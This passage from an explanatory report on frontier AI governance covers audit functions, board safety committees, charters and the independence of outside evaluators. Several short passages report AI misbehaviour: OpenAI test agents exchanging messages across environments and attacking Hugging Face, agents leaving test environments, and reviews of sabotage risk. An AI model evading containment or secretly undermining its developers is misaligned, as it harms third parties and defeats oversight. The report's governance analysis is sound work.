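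Critics have several objections. First-line staff often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may be too close to the first to challenge it, or may lack the skills to do so. Several layers of checking can give a false sense of security, because everyone assumes somebody else is in charge. The layers also take time and money. The second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, perhaps without realising it.

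Schuett thinks these objections call for better implementation rather than a different governance model. That is plausible, and the Code's rules on separation, resources and incentives address some of the objections. Selective information seems the hardest problem to solve at an AI developer, since the people best able to interpret a test result may be the ones who trained the model. It helps if the second line can read compute logs and raw test outputs itself.

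### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company faces, while a chief audit executive tells it how much to trust that assessment, for example by reporting flaws in the method behind it.

Schuett argues that auditors could find faults in a developer's safety work that its own researchers miss or play down. For example, the developer might not test for a particular capability, or its laboratory results might not predict how the model behaves in use. Auditors could examine how the developer chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results. They could also attend other meetings, interview staff and read documents to learn whether the developer follows its safety framework. This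 seems especially useful for commitments to pause development, because a pause would be so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who believes a model shows signs of seeking power while the research lead wants to release it. And they could give directors a source of information other than the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. Schuett thinks the episode shows how much such information gaps can matter, but does not claim an audit team would have changed the outcome.

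Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it and that it depends on individual auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last limitation is serious in AI because an experienced bank auditor could confirm that a virology test took place on schedule but probably could not tell whether it measured anything dangerous.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance (such as who can approve or override a release). Auditing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, and the results soon go out of date as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance changes more slowly, and auditors can examine it with established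 methods. A developer could therefore start with governance and systems, while its chief audit executive brings in outside specialists for the models. This arrangement, which Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing, exposes less sensitive information than handing the whole job to an outside firm, but it may raise more doubts about independence.

They also recommend auditing different things at different frequencies, and cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days.

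### An allocation for 1,500 people

Suppose that the developer in the invented training run has 1,500 employees. It could meet the Code's presumption with the following allocation:

| Role | Decides | Checks | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee (oversight) | Whether to approve the framework, and who leads internal audit | How executives manage risk | Full board |
| Chief executive | Whether to release a model or resume a paused run | The executives below | Full board |
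| Head of research (ownership) | How to train models, within the framework | Research leads | Chief executive |
| Head of product (ownership) | How customers can use models, within the framework | Product managers | Chief executive |
| Chief risk officer (support and monitoring) | Which tests to run, and whether to pause training for up to three days | Whether research and product follow the framework | Chief executive, with a direct line to the risk committee |
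| Chief audit executive (assurance) | Which controls to examine, under a plan that the committee approves | All the executives, including the chief risk officer | Risk committee |

The chief risk officer has 45 staff, 30 of whom run evaluations. The chief audit executive has five auditors and a budget for outside specialists. This company chose these numbers and the three-day pause itself, since the Code specifies neither.

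The evaluation team reports to the chief risk officer so that the head of research cannot cancel a test. But this makes the chief risk officer responsible for both running the tests and monitoring compliance, which is a reason to overlook the evaluation team's mistakes. The auditors therefore check that team themselves by comparing its register with the compute log every 30 days.

On day 40 the evaluation team skips its test because the research engineers want the chips. On day 60 an auditor doing the monthly comparison finds that the register has no entry for 8 × 10^25 operations. The chief audit executive tells the chief risk officer and the risk committee the same day, without needing anyone's permission. The chief risk officer pauses the run and orders the test. If the scores are worrying, the chief executive decides whether training can resume and gives the committee written reasons.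 In the original example, nobody completed another check until day 81, so the monthly comparison brings the skipped test to light three weeks earlier.

### An allocation for 40 people

A 40-person firm can use the lighter rules if it counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Under the EU's usual definition, it must have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The size of any parent company also counts, so a small laboratory inside a large group may not qualify.

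Suppose the founder is both chief executive and head of research, and therefore owns the risk. The chief operating officer, who does not run product development, monitors it. A non-executive director is responsible for oversight. If the board consisted only of the founder and other managers, they would be supervising themselves.

The firm has no internal audit team. Once a year the chief operating officer drafts the framework assessment and the director decides whether to approve it. This appears to satisfy the Code, but the chief operating officer is assessing their own monitoring. The director could pay an outside reviewer a modest fee to spend a few days comparing the test register with the compute log. Because the chief operating officer reports to the founder, the director should meet the officer without the founder present, and the founder should need the director's consent to dismiss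 the officer or cut their pay.

### Common failures

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) warns that companies can leave gaps in risk coverage if they do not clearly assign the work of implementing a framework, and that without oversight, nobody may be held accountable for a failure. Even a company that fills every role can get poor results, as a few changes to the 1,500-person example show.

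If the head of research also served as chief risk officer, the person who wanted the chips on day 40 would decide whether skipping the test was acceptable. The register might still contain a properly signed exception, so a reviewer should look at who approved each exception and what they stood to gain.

If the evaluation team had a duty to test but no reserved chips, it could miss the deadline without anyone deciding to break the rules. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which was working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. To catch such a shortfall early, the risk committee could compare the chip-hours the evaluation team received each month with the number promised.

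If the chief audit executive reported to the chief risk officer, the finding on day 60 would go first to the person whose team had skipped the test. That person could ask for softer wording or hold the report back until training ended. An executive who set the auditor's pay could apply the same pressure, even if the auditor reported to someone else. The board committee should control the auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal.

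### What four developers have published

Outsiders can look for many of these roles in a company's safety framework. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk. The frameworks that four large developers published in the first half of 2025 allocated the work as follows:

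| Developer | Who decided | Who advised or monitored | Who provided oversight or assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who also received reports of non-compliance | The board, and an outside compliance review |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | A board committee on safety and security |
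| Google DeepMind | Internal councils that approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold | The AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviewed how the framework was working | No auditor named |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Staff who assessed models and recommended whether to deploy them | Internal audit and the board |

Anthropic had the most clearly named officer, but it gave that officer duties that the Code's presumption keeps separate. The Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions and also oversaw compliance with the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. If the chief science officer is also responsible for research, the appointment would not meet the Code's condition for the monitoring executive, though Anthropic could argue that its arrangement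 satisfies Measure 8.1 in another way. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided whether to accept them. But leadership also appointed the group's members, so the group's influence depended on the people it advised. The board could reverse a decision if it heard about the disagreement. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, just before enforcement of the EU rules began, OpenAI outlined how its practices align with the Code.

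Google DeepMind relied on councils, which can bring together people with different expertise, but an outsider cannot tell from the framework which individual would be accountable for a missed test. Microsoft came closest to the three lines model, because its framework placed the work under the company's existing internal audit function. In 2022 Schuett noted that large technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, all seemed to have such a function. However, their auditors may not examine the development of frontier models. As late as December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

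The influence of the internal monitoring teams that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised the White House will depend largely on whom they report to. A team under an independent risk executive would strengthen the second line, but one under the head of research would have little power to challenge a training schedule. Neither could replace an audit team that reports to the board.

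## Giving a standing committee its members and powers

When an internal auditor finds a skipped test, somebody on the board has to read the finding and be able to act on it. That is usually the job of a standing committee, and the White House commitment calls for one at each signatory. Whether the committee can do this job depends largely on its charter, which defines its membership and powers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out options for most of the choices in a charter. The paper covers boards that promote ethical behaviour in general, but a committee that checks compliance faces the same choices.

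### Legal form

A committee can be part of the company or a separate legal entity. An internal committee's members are employees, who know where to find information. But senior managers can disband it, and members may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. An external committee works under a contract, which can oblige the company to follow the committee's decisions. Its members have less reason to put the company's interests first, though they take longer to learn how the company works. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to give up so much control. Their main example of a company that did is Meta, whose Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a limited liability company that has contracts with the board's members.

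A committee of non-executive directors falls between these forms, because its members have legal authority over managers without working for them. In OpenAI's unusual version, the members of the Safety and Security Committee are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, puts the foundation's stake in the company at 26%, but the foundation alone appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. These appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a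 memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The main ones for the committee are:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Place | The committee belongs to the foundation, not the company |
| Power | It can require safety measures, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Legal basis | A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions |
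| Chair | The chair stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings |
| Duty | On safety and security, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders |
| Independence | Within a year, at least one foundation director besides the chair must also be off the company's board |
| Changes | California's attorney general gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority |

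The contract matters because the company is a separate legal entity. Without the contract, a committee that objected to a release might have to persuade the foundation's board to replace the company's directors, which would be slow and drastic. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and disputes under it go to a San Francisco court. These terms make the committee harder to abolish than an ordinary board committee. It is less clear how far the foundation could narrow the committee's authority. OpenAI promised that the committee would keep its power to halt releases, but the memorandum allows for material changes to the committee's authority and gives the attorney general notice of them but no veto.

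### Appointing and removing members

Schuett and colleagues think the first appointments are especially important, and suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should often make them. Google's experience supports this. In 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial members, and a third member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed it a week after announcing it. A formation committee that consulted employees before the announcement might have discovered their objections.

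Members who use their powers can also lose their seats. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman left the board when he returned to the company four days later. Schuett and colleagues recommend requiring a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and never counting disagreement with the member's decisions as such a reason.

Anthropic has gone furthest in separating appointments from management. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher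 Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect directors. In 2023 it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It can now elect and remove four of the seven directors.

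The trust has little direct power over compliance. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If they learned that Anthropic had skipped a test, they could question the directors and eventually replace a majority of them, but they could not order the test or pause the training run. They had a right to be consulted on changes to the 2025 safety policy, but they could not veto them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the filing unless Bilanz means that the trust can act through the directors.

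Even the trust's majority depends on filling every seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. Anthropic was about to rewrite its share structure, so the tie-break rule may have changed. Still, an overseer can lose its majority by being slow to fill a seat.

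#### What the share filing disclosed

Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public and listed on 19 November. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share's votes follow those of public shareholders if most founders cannot agree. The Class F share lapses once the company holding it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

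The trust and the founders can therefore elect the whole board between them. Public investors cannot force Anthropic to drop an expensive safety commitment or to keep one.

The rules for changing the trust matter as much as the rules for electing directors. In 2023 a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article presented this as a failsafe against the trustees. The blog AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, as loops pointed out.

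Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees are to receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less so against the people who run the company, whom it most needs to check. Employees might be hard to persuade, although most of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board in November 2023.

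### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A committee that checks compliance during development needs technical knowledge most, because its members have to recognise when a manager's reassuring explanation of a test result is wrong.

OpenAI's committee has become stronger in this respect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, joined in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A member who says this publicly on arrival is unlikely to accept management's assurances too easily. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so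 his appointment also seems to meet the condition for a second director from outside that board, about seven weeks before the deadline.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience in a heavily regulated industry is useful for judging procedures, but neither member comes from AI research, so they would need technical advisers who do not report to the research managers. A committee of two also has no majority if its members disagree.

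Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid at OpenAI than at Anthropic's trust. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties to each board. That seems a weak remedy, since understanding a conflict doesn't remove it. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that two recent appointees to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

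Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but Anthropic is less strict about the independence of its board. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

A charter can exclude people with shares in the developer or large contracts with it, and make members sit out decisions in which they have a personal interest. The committee must then be large enough to work without the members who sit out. If two members of a five-person committee step aside and the other three vote by simple majority, two people can decide. In a committee of three, one conflicted member would leave two people, whose votes might tie.

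### Information, staff and budget

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information from its board, send it late or bury it in long documents, sometimes unintentionally. They expect internal audit and outside assurance to be the most objective sources. The committee's charter should therefore give it the right to see original records, question employees without their managers present and receive regular reports from the auditors.

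The chair of OpenAI's committee receives everything regularly shared with the company's directors, plus anything else the directors receive about safety and security. This right is valuable, but it doesn't help if management tells the directors nothing.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why that matters. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed by May that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. A charter could avoid the problem by listing events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, that staff must report directly to the committee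 even if nobody yet thinks they are serious.

Committees have had very different resources. Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta paid into a trust several years in advance so that the company could not cut funding after an unwelcome decision. The police technology company Axon paid each member of its AI ethics board $15,000 a year, made up of a $5,000 base and $5,000 for each of two official meetings. An outside group, the Policing Project, provided staff support.

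The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its grant-making. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the foundation with reasonable services, resources and personnel free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. But employees on loan would be checking their own employer and would later go back to working for it. The committee would do better to hire a few analysts itself and borrow engineers only when it needs help with a particular system.

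### Advisory or binding decisions

A company can ignore an advisory committee or forget to consult it. In 2022, Axon announced plans to develop Taser-equipped drones for schools, without first asking its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board after three years. Axon later created a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Members of an advisory board have few ways to put pressure on a company. They can resign, which attracts publicity but also removes the people most willing to object. A charter can give them power before it comes to that. It could forbid the company to announce or start certain projects until the committee has responded, and require managers to give written reasons when they reject its advice.

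In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's. They noted that a company can still defy a binding decision by breaking the contract and facing the legal consequences. Companies may also be legally unable to transfer some powers. They describe one compromise, in which the board of directors can override the ethics board, but only with as large a majority as the ethics board had.

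Voting rules matter too, because a committee that needs nearly everyone present and in agreement will tend to do nothing. A compliance committee's charter could make it easier to pause than to resume. On a committee of five, two votes might be enough to start a short pause, and three might be needed to end it early. Two members could then obstruct the company repeatedly, so the charter should require a majority for a second pause on the same facts.

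### Power to delay training or release

OpenAI's committee provides the best available evidence that such a body can delay a release. In testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

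This partly answers the critic Robert Weissman, who in October 2025 called the nonprofit's control of the company illusory because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not asked for anything very costly.

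Other delays may not have involved the committee. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision, which suggests that management made it, as management normally does.

At Anthropic it is less clear who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who had looked at the company's filing, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board.

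A power to stop releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models were still in testing. OpenAI's committee may have the authority to intervene during testing, since it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and has the right to approve safety and security actions. But the attorneys general spelled out a power to halt only for releases, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". A charter should name each activity the committee can stop: training, testing, use inside the company and release.

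It also needs to let the committee act quickly. In the invented training run, the auditor reports the missing test on day 60, and the chief risk officer can pause training for only three days. If the committee met only every 90 days and the chief executive resumed the run after the pause, the developer would have used about 87% of the planned computing power by the next meeting on day 90. An emergency meeting at two days' notice would take place on day 62, while training was still paused at 60%. Meta's Oversight Board gives its members at least two days' notice of remote meetings, and less in an imminent emergency, so this timetable is realistic.

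### China's ethics review committees

China requires some organisations to obtain a committee's approval before AI research begins. Under its trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, an organisation working on AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again.

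The committee can approve a project, require changes or reject it, and it must follow up on approved work. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some higher-risk projects, including systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules specifically for AI ethics, so a developer in China should check which text now applies before copying the 2023 requirements.

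Unlike a power over releases, the Chinese system covers the early stages of development. But the organisation appoints its own committee, so independence is still a problem. A committee that gives approval at the start can also learn little about abilities that a model acquires halfway through training, and a follow-up some months later could come after training has finished.

### A model charter

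This summary is for a developer with about 1,500 employees, as in the earlier example. The numbers are suggestions, and a smaller company could reduce them.

| Subject | Clause | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | The committee consists of five non-executive directors. Its powers are in the company's constitution or a contract, and managers cannot dissolve it. | OpenAI's committee needed a contract to bind a separate company |
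| Appointment | An independent panel nominates members and consults employees before any announcement. | Google closed its council after a week |
| Removal | Removal requires a two-thirds board vote and proof of misconduct or incapacity. Disagreement with a decision is not a ground. | Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman left the board |
| Vacancies | The panel fills an empty seat within 60 days. The chief executive has no casting vote on safety. | One vacancy cost the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust their majority |
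| Expertise | At least two members can interpret model evaluations without management's help. | Neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee comes from AI research |
| Conflicts | Members hold no shares in the developer and do not run a major customer or supplier. | Two OpenAI directors run companies that are its customers |
| Information | Staff report listed events directly to the committee within 24 hours. Members can see original records and question any employee. | OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack |
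| Resources | The committee hires its own analysts and receives its budget two years in advance. | OpenAI's committee has no publicly known staff |
| Consultation | The company does not announce or begin a listed project until the committee has responded. | Axon announced its drone plans without asking its board |
| Pausing work | Two members can pause training, testing, internal use or release for 14 days. A majority can extend the pause. | The Hugging Face attack happened before release |
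| Urgent meetings | Any member or the chief audit executive can call a meeting at two days' notice. | In the invented run, a quarterly meeting would come 30 days after the finding |
| Publication | The committee reports each use of its powers once a year, leaving out only security-sensitive details. | OpenAI's two formal delay requests came to light in a court case |
| Amendment | The charter is public. Changes need the committee's consent and 60 days' notice. | The agreement behind Anthropic's trust is secret, and founders and employees may be able to overrule it |

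## Choosing and paying an outside reviewer

An internal auditor might find the test that the developer skipped on day 40 of the invented training run, and a committee with the right charter could act on the finding. But regulators, customers and rival developers would still have only the company's account of what happened. An outside reviewer can give them a second account and check the internal auditors' work.

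Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to improve compliance as well as confirm it. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviews might also ease competitive pressure between developers. A company that bases its acceptable level of risk on rivals' releases has less reason to lower its standards if a credible reviewer reports that those rivals are keeping theirs.

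Employees may also hold back information. Some fear retaliation, some doubt that speaking up will change anything, and some could lose money if a bad finding delays a release. Private interviews help, and so does a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow staff to say.

### Costs in money, time and security

Reviewers usually charge by time, so a company pays more if its records are scattered across many teams. Suppose four reviewers each spend 30 working days at the 1,500-person developer and charge $3,000 a day. Their total fee is $360,000. If they interview 40 employees, and each employee spends two hours preparing and two hours in the interview, the review also uses 160 hours of staff time, about a month of one person's work. Lawyers and senior managers also have to negotiate what the reviewers can see.

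These sums are small for a company that trains models on the scale of the example, but they might not be for the 40-person firm, because negotiating a contract can take as long there as at a large company. Homewood and colleagues suggest doing an internal review first and giving the outside reviewers a single contact person.

The security risk of using an outside reviewer is harder to estimate. A reviewer may learn how the developer protects its model weights, how it trains its models and when it plans to release them, so an attacker could target the reviewer instead of the developer. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but a developer can't use that figure to work out how risky any one review is.

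The nonprofit evaluator METR had two near-misses in 2026. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. Reviews can also improve a developer's security. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

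### Six kinds of firm

In May 2025 Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that could review compliance with a safety framework:

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
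| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) score highly on everything except AI expertise. In 2017 they audited every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and they already check compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act. But they might find the market for AI reviews too small, or the work too risky for their reputations. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier models far better, but had never done a compliance review.

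Consulting firms resemble the Big Four but rarely offer structured compliance reviews. AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, are good at turning a general policy into specific procedures. However, they mostly check products built on models, and their usual clients don't need strong security.

Security firms could test how well a developer protects its weights. One such firm, Mandiant, belongs to Google, so it could not independently review Google, and Google's rivals might not want to give it access. Law firms are skilled at interviewing staff and gathering evidence, and in many countries legal privilege protects what they find. That might make employees more candid, but it might also help a developer keep a damaging report from a regulator.

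A company should not simply add up these ratings. A reviewer with weak security may be unacceptable however well it scores elsewhere, and a low score for AI expertise matters little if the job is to compare two sets of records. The table also omits independence and staff availability, both of which have since become serious problems.

Because no kind of firm does well on every criterion, Homewood and colleagues consider combining them. The developer can contract several firms separately, hire a consortium, or hire a main firm that subcontracts some of the work. Their "more ambitious" option pairs a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm.

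In the invented training run, the accountants could compare the test register with the compute log and check who had signed each exception. The evaluation firm could rerun the missing test on the saved copy and judge whether the gap mattered. But each firm might assume the other had checked whether the tests ran properly. A main contractor that signs a single conclusion would reduce that risk, but it might tone down the specialists' criticisms. The specialists should therefore have the right to attach their own opinion.

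### How the ratings have held up

METR has gained a lot of experience since Homewood and colleagues wrote. In October 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing its gpt-oss models and Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model secretly undermines the people it works for. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing an unredacted version. Two months later METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. In both cases METR wrote a second review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public report.

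These were mainly adequacy reviews, because METR was assessing an argument about risk. They show that an evaluation firm can examine a developer's reasoning in detail. They are weaker evidence that it could check hundreds of records against a framework, so the "low" rating for compliance reviews may still be about right. METR's near-misses are also consistent with the "medium" rating for evaluation firms on handling sensitive information.

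The table rates consulting firms low on both AI expertise and compliance reviews, but Accenture is harder to rate. In September 2026 Anthropic made Accenture its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer that works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. A buyer should therefore rate the team that will do the review, because a firm's general category can be misleading. Faculty's AI expertise still doesn't show whether Accenture can review compliance with a safety framework.

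Anthropic also works with SecureBio, whose virology test OpenAI used on GPT-5. SecureBio is the sort of domain expert that Homewood and colleagues would add to a hybrid team. Anthropic already has something like a hybrid team in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, but none of the three is an accounting firm with long experience of compliance work.

### What counts as independent

Under the EU Code's glossary, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out financial and operational dependence, and specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

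Suppose that a reviewer with 40 staff earns $10 million a year, of which $3 million comes from the developer it is reviewing. Its costs are $9 million. If the developer left, income would fall to $7 million, and the reviewer would have to cut costs by 22% to break even. That could mean dismissing nine people. The two definitions would apply as follows:

| Requirement | Source | Result for the invented reviewer |
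|---|---|---|
| No financial dependence | EU Code and Anthropic | Probably fails, since losing the client would force large cuts |
| No operational dependence | EU Code and Anthropic | Fails if it could not do its other work without the developer's computers or free use of its models |
| No management dependence | EU Code | Passes unless the developer has a say in who runs the firm |
| Freedom from control in reaching conclusions | EU Code | Passes unless the developer can dictate or change its findings |
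| No equity | Anthropic | Passes if the firm holds no shares in the developer |

The reviewer could dispute the first row, because the Code's definition contains no percentage. If the developer had paid three years' fees in advance and could not recover them, getting 30% of its income from the developer would threaten the reviewer's independence much less. A reviewer that got only 5% of its income from the developer might still depend on it if other clients hired the reviewer because it worked for that developer.

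Donations from a developer's employees can also create a conflict of interest. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, so Anthropic could not punish it by cancelling a contract. But donors who own Anthropic shares would have a financial stake in Transluce's findings. Publishing the percentages at least lets readers judge the risk.

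The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, proposes a stricter test. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the developer. It would also ban payment that depends on the findings, and calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

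Accenture seems to fail the first of these conditions. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it might pass a test of financial dependence. But if much of its consulting business relies on Claude, it may depend on Anthropic operationally, and it would have a reason to avoid findings that worried its own customers.

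The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer, or to be invited back, has a reason to be lenient even if the firm's accounts show no problem. A contract could address some of this by requiring reviewers to disclose any approach about a job and forbidding the developer to hire them for a year after the review. It can do much less about the hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman also raises.

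Some reviewers avoid the payment problem by working unpaid. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but the reviewer then needs other income. It also doesn't remove the developer's control over publication, since the contract extracts OpenAI published required assessors to get its written approval before publishing.

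### An experiment on how to pay auditors

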